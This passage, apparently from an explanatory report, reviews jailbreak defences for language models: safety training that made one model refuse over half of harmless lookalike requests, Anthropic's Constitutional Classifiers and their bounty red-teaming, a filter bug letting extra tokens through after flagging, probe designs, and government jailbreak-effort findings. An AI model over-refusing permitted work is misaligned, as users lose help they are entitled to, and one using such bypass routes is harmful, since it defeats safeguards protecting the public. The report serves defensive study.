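| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

(The lookalikes in the last column are harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.)

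Training on harmful examples alone almost eliminated successful disguised attacks, but the model refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. It would have seemed the safest version if judged only by how often disguised attacks succeeded. Adding the harmless examples reduced over-refusal to 1.6%, while disguised attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

Plain examples gave little protection against disguised requests, as mismatched generalisation would predict. With disguised examples, 20.8% of plain requests still succeeded. The model seems not to have learned a general idea of a harmful request from either set alone.

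The 1.7% success rate is for new prompts that the researchers made the same way as the training examples. The 14.0% rate for DAN-style templates is a better guide to how well the training works on jailbreaks from other sources. Neither set of prompts was adapted in response to the trained model's refusals, so a persistent attacker could succeed more often.

Unlike the summarisers, this training did not make the model less helpful overall. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29, though its score on another test of helpfulness fell slightly. The training does require a lot of data. A few thousand safety examples made a large difference, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary ones, for the model to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time. A developer who discovers a new kind of jailbreak also has to train the model again.

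### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses harmless examples in much the same way to train separate filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list restricts advice on purifying certain chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model without the usual refusals writes prompts and answers for both categories. Anthropic then translates these examples, paraphrases them or puts them into known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the list and generate more examples.

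Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. The researchers estimate that they spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attempt got six answers that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

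That early version refused far too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but its main tests were automated. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

In the test with 405 participants, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer as harmful.

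Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs in 2026. The table shows how much computation each used relative to separate prompt and answer filters, the serious weaknesses testers found in it, and the share of real traffic it refused.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
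| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence that the final system is also the most secure is weaker. If it had the same true rate of weaknesses as the two-stage system, testers would still find at most one weakness in 198,000 queries about half the time. The new design also accounts for less of the drop in refusals than it seems to. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its newer version of the separate filters had already reduced the rate to 0.073%. Two of the other designs had lower refusal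 rates than the final one.

The linear probe is cheap to run, but training it was difficult. Each training conversation had a single label, harmful or harmless, while the probe had to produce a score after every token. The same innocent opening could appear in both kinds of conversation, so ordinary training would push its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave token t the weight

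wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / [sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens],

where zₜ is the probe's smoothed harm score at that token and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. An innocent opening gets little weight, so the probe can treat it as harmless until something harmful appears. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a lot of weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. This should be useful against padded prompts, where a long innocent passage comes before the request.

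The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic from the probe to the more expensive classifier, then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than a second, separate classifier's did. However, the probe flagged harmless science questions more often, which is one reason to check its alarms before refusing.

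Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker would have to manipulate the model's internal representations as well as its answer. The human testing gives some evidence that the whole system is hard to fool, since testers could keep revising their attacks after failures, but it does not isolate the probe's contribution.

The classifiers in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not designed to stop a persuasive request for hate speech or a wordy one about fraud.

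### How well current models resist

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some attacks now take much more work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart, using only certain kinds of harmful request, and found that jailbreaking one took about 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other.

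*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives similar figures. For some models, the time needed for a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. This gap would make sense if developers put their strongest filters on a few subjects. On other subjects, the model's safety training may be almost the only defence against a persuasive or wordy prompt.

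More capable models were not reliably more resistant to jailbreaks. In Davies's data, scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

Anthropic's recent models show how much protection filters can provide. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document describing the models' tests and safeguards, Fable 5's filters detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, which limits what an attacker can gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the same approach. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying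 model, but Fable 5.1, which is publicly available, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

The time experts need to find a jailbreak is an incomplete measure of a defence's resistance, because a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take seconds to copy. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks is meant to account for this. It rates a jailbreak on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. An argument tailored to one request would score lower on the number of tasks than a shared template that worked for many. A jailbreak that gives the attacker no gain over existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of the other factors.

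Automation could also greatly reduce the human effort needed to find jailbreaks that once took an expert many hours, even if the safeguards stayed the same. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
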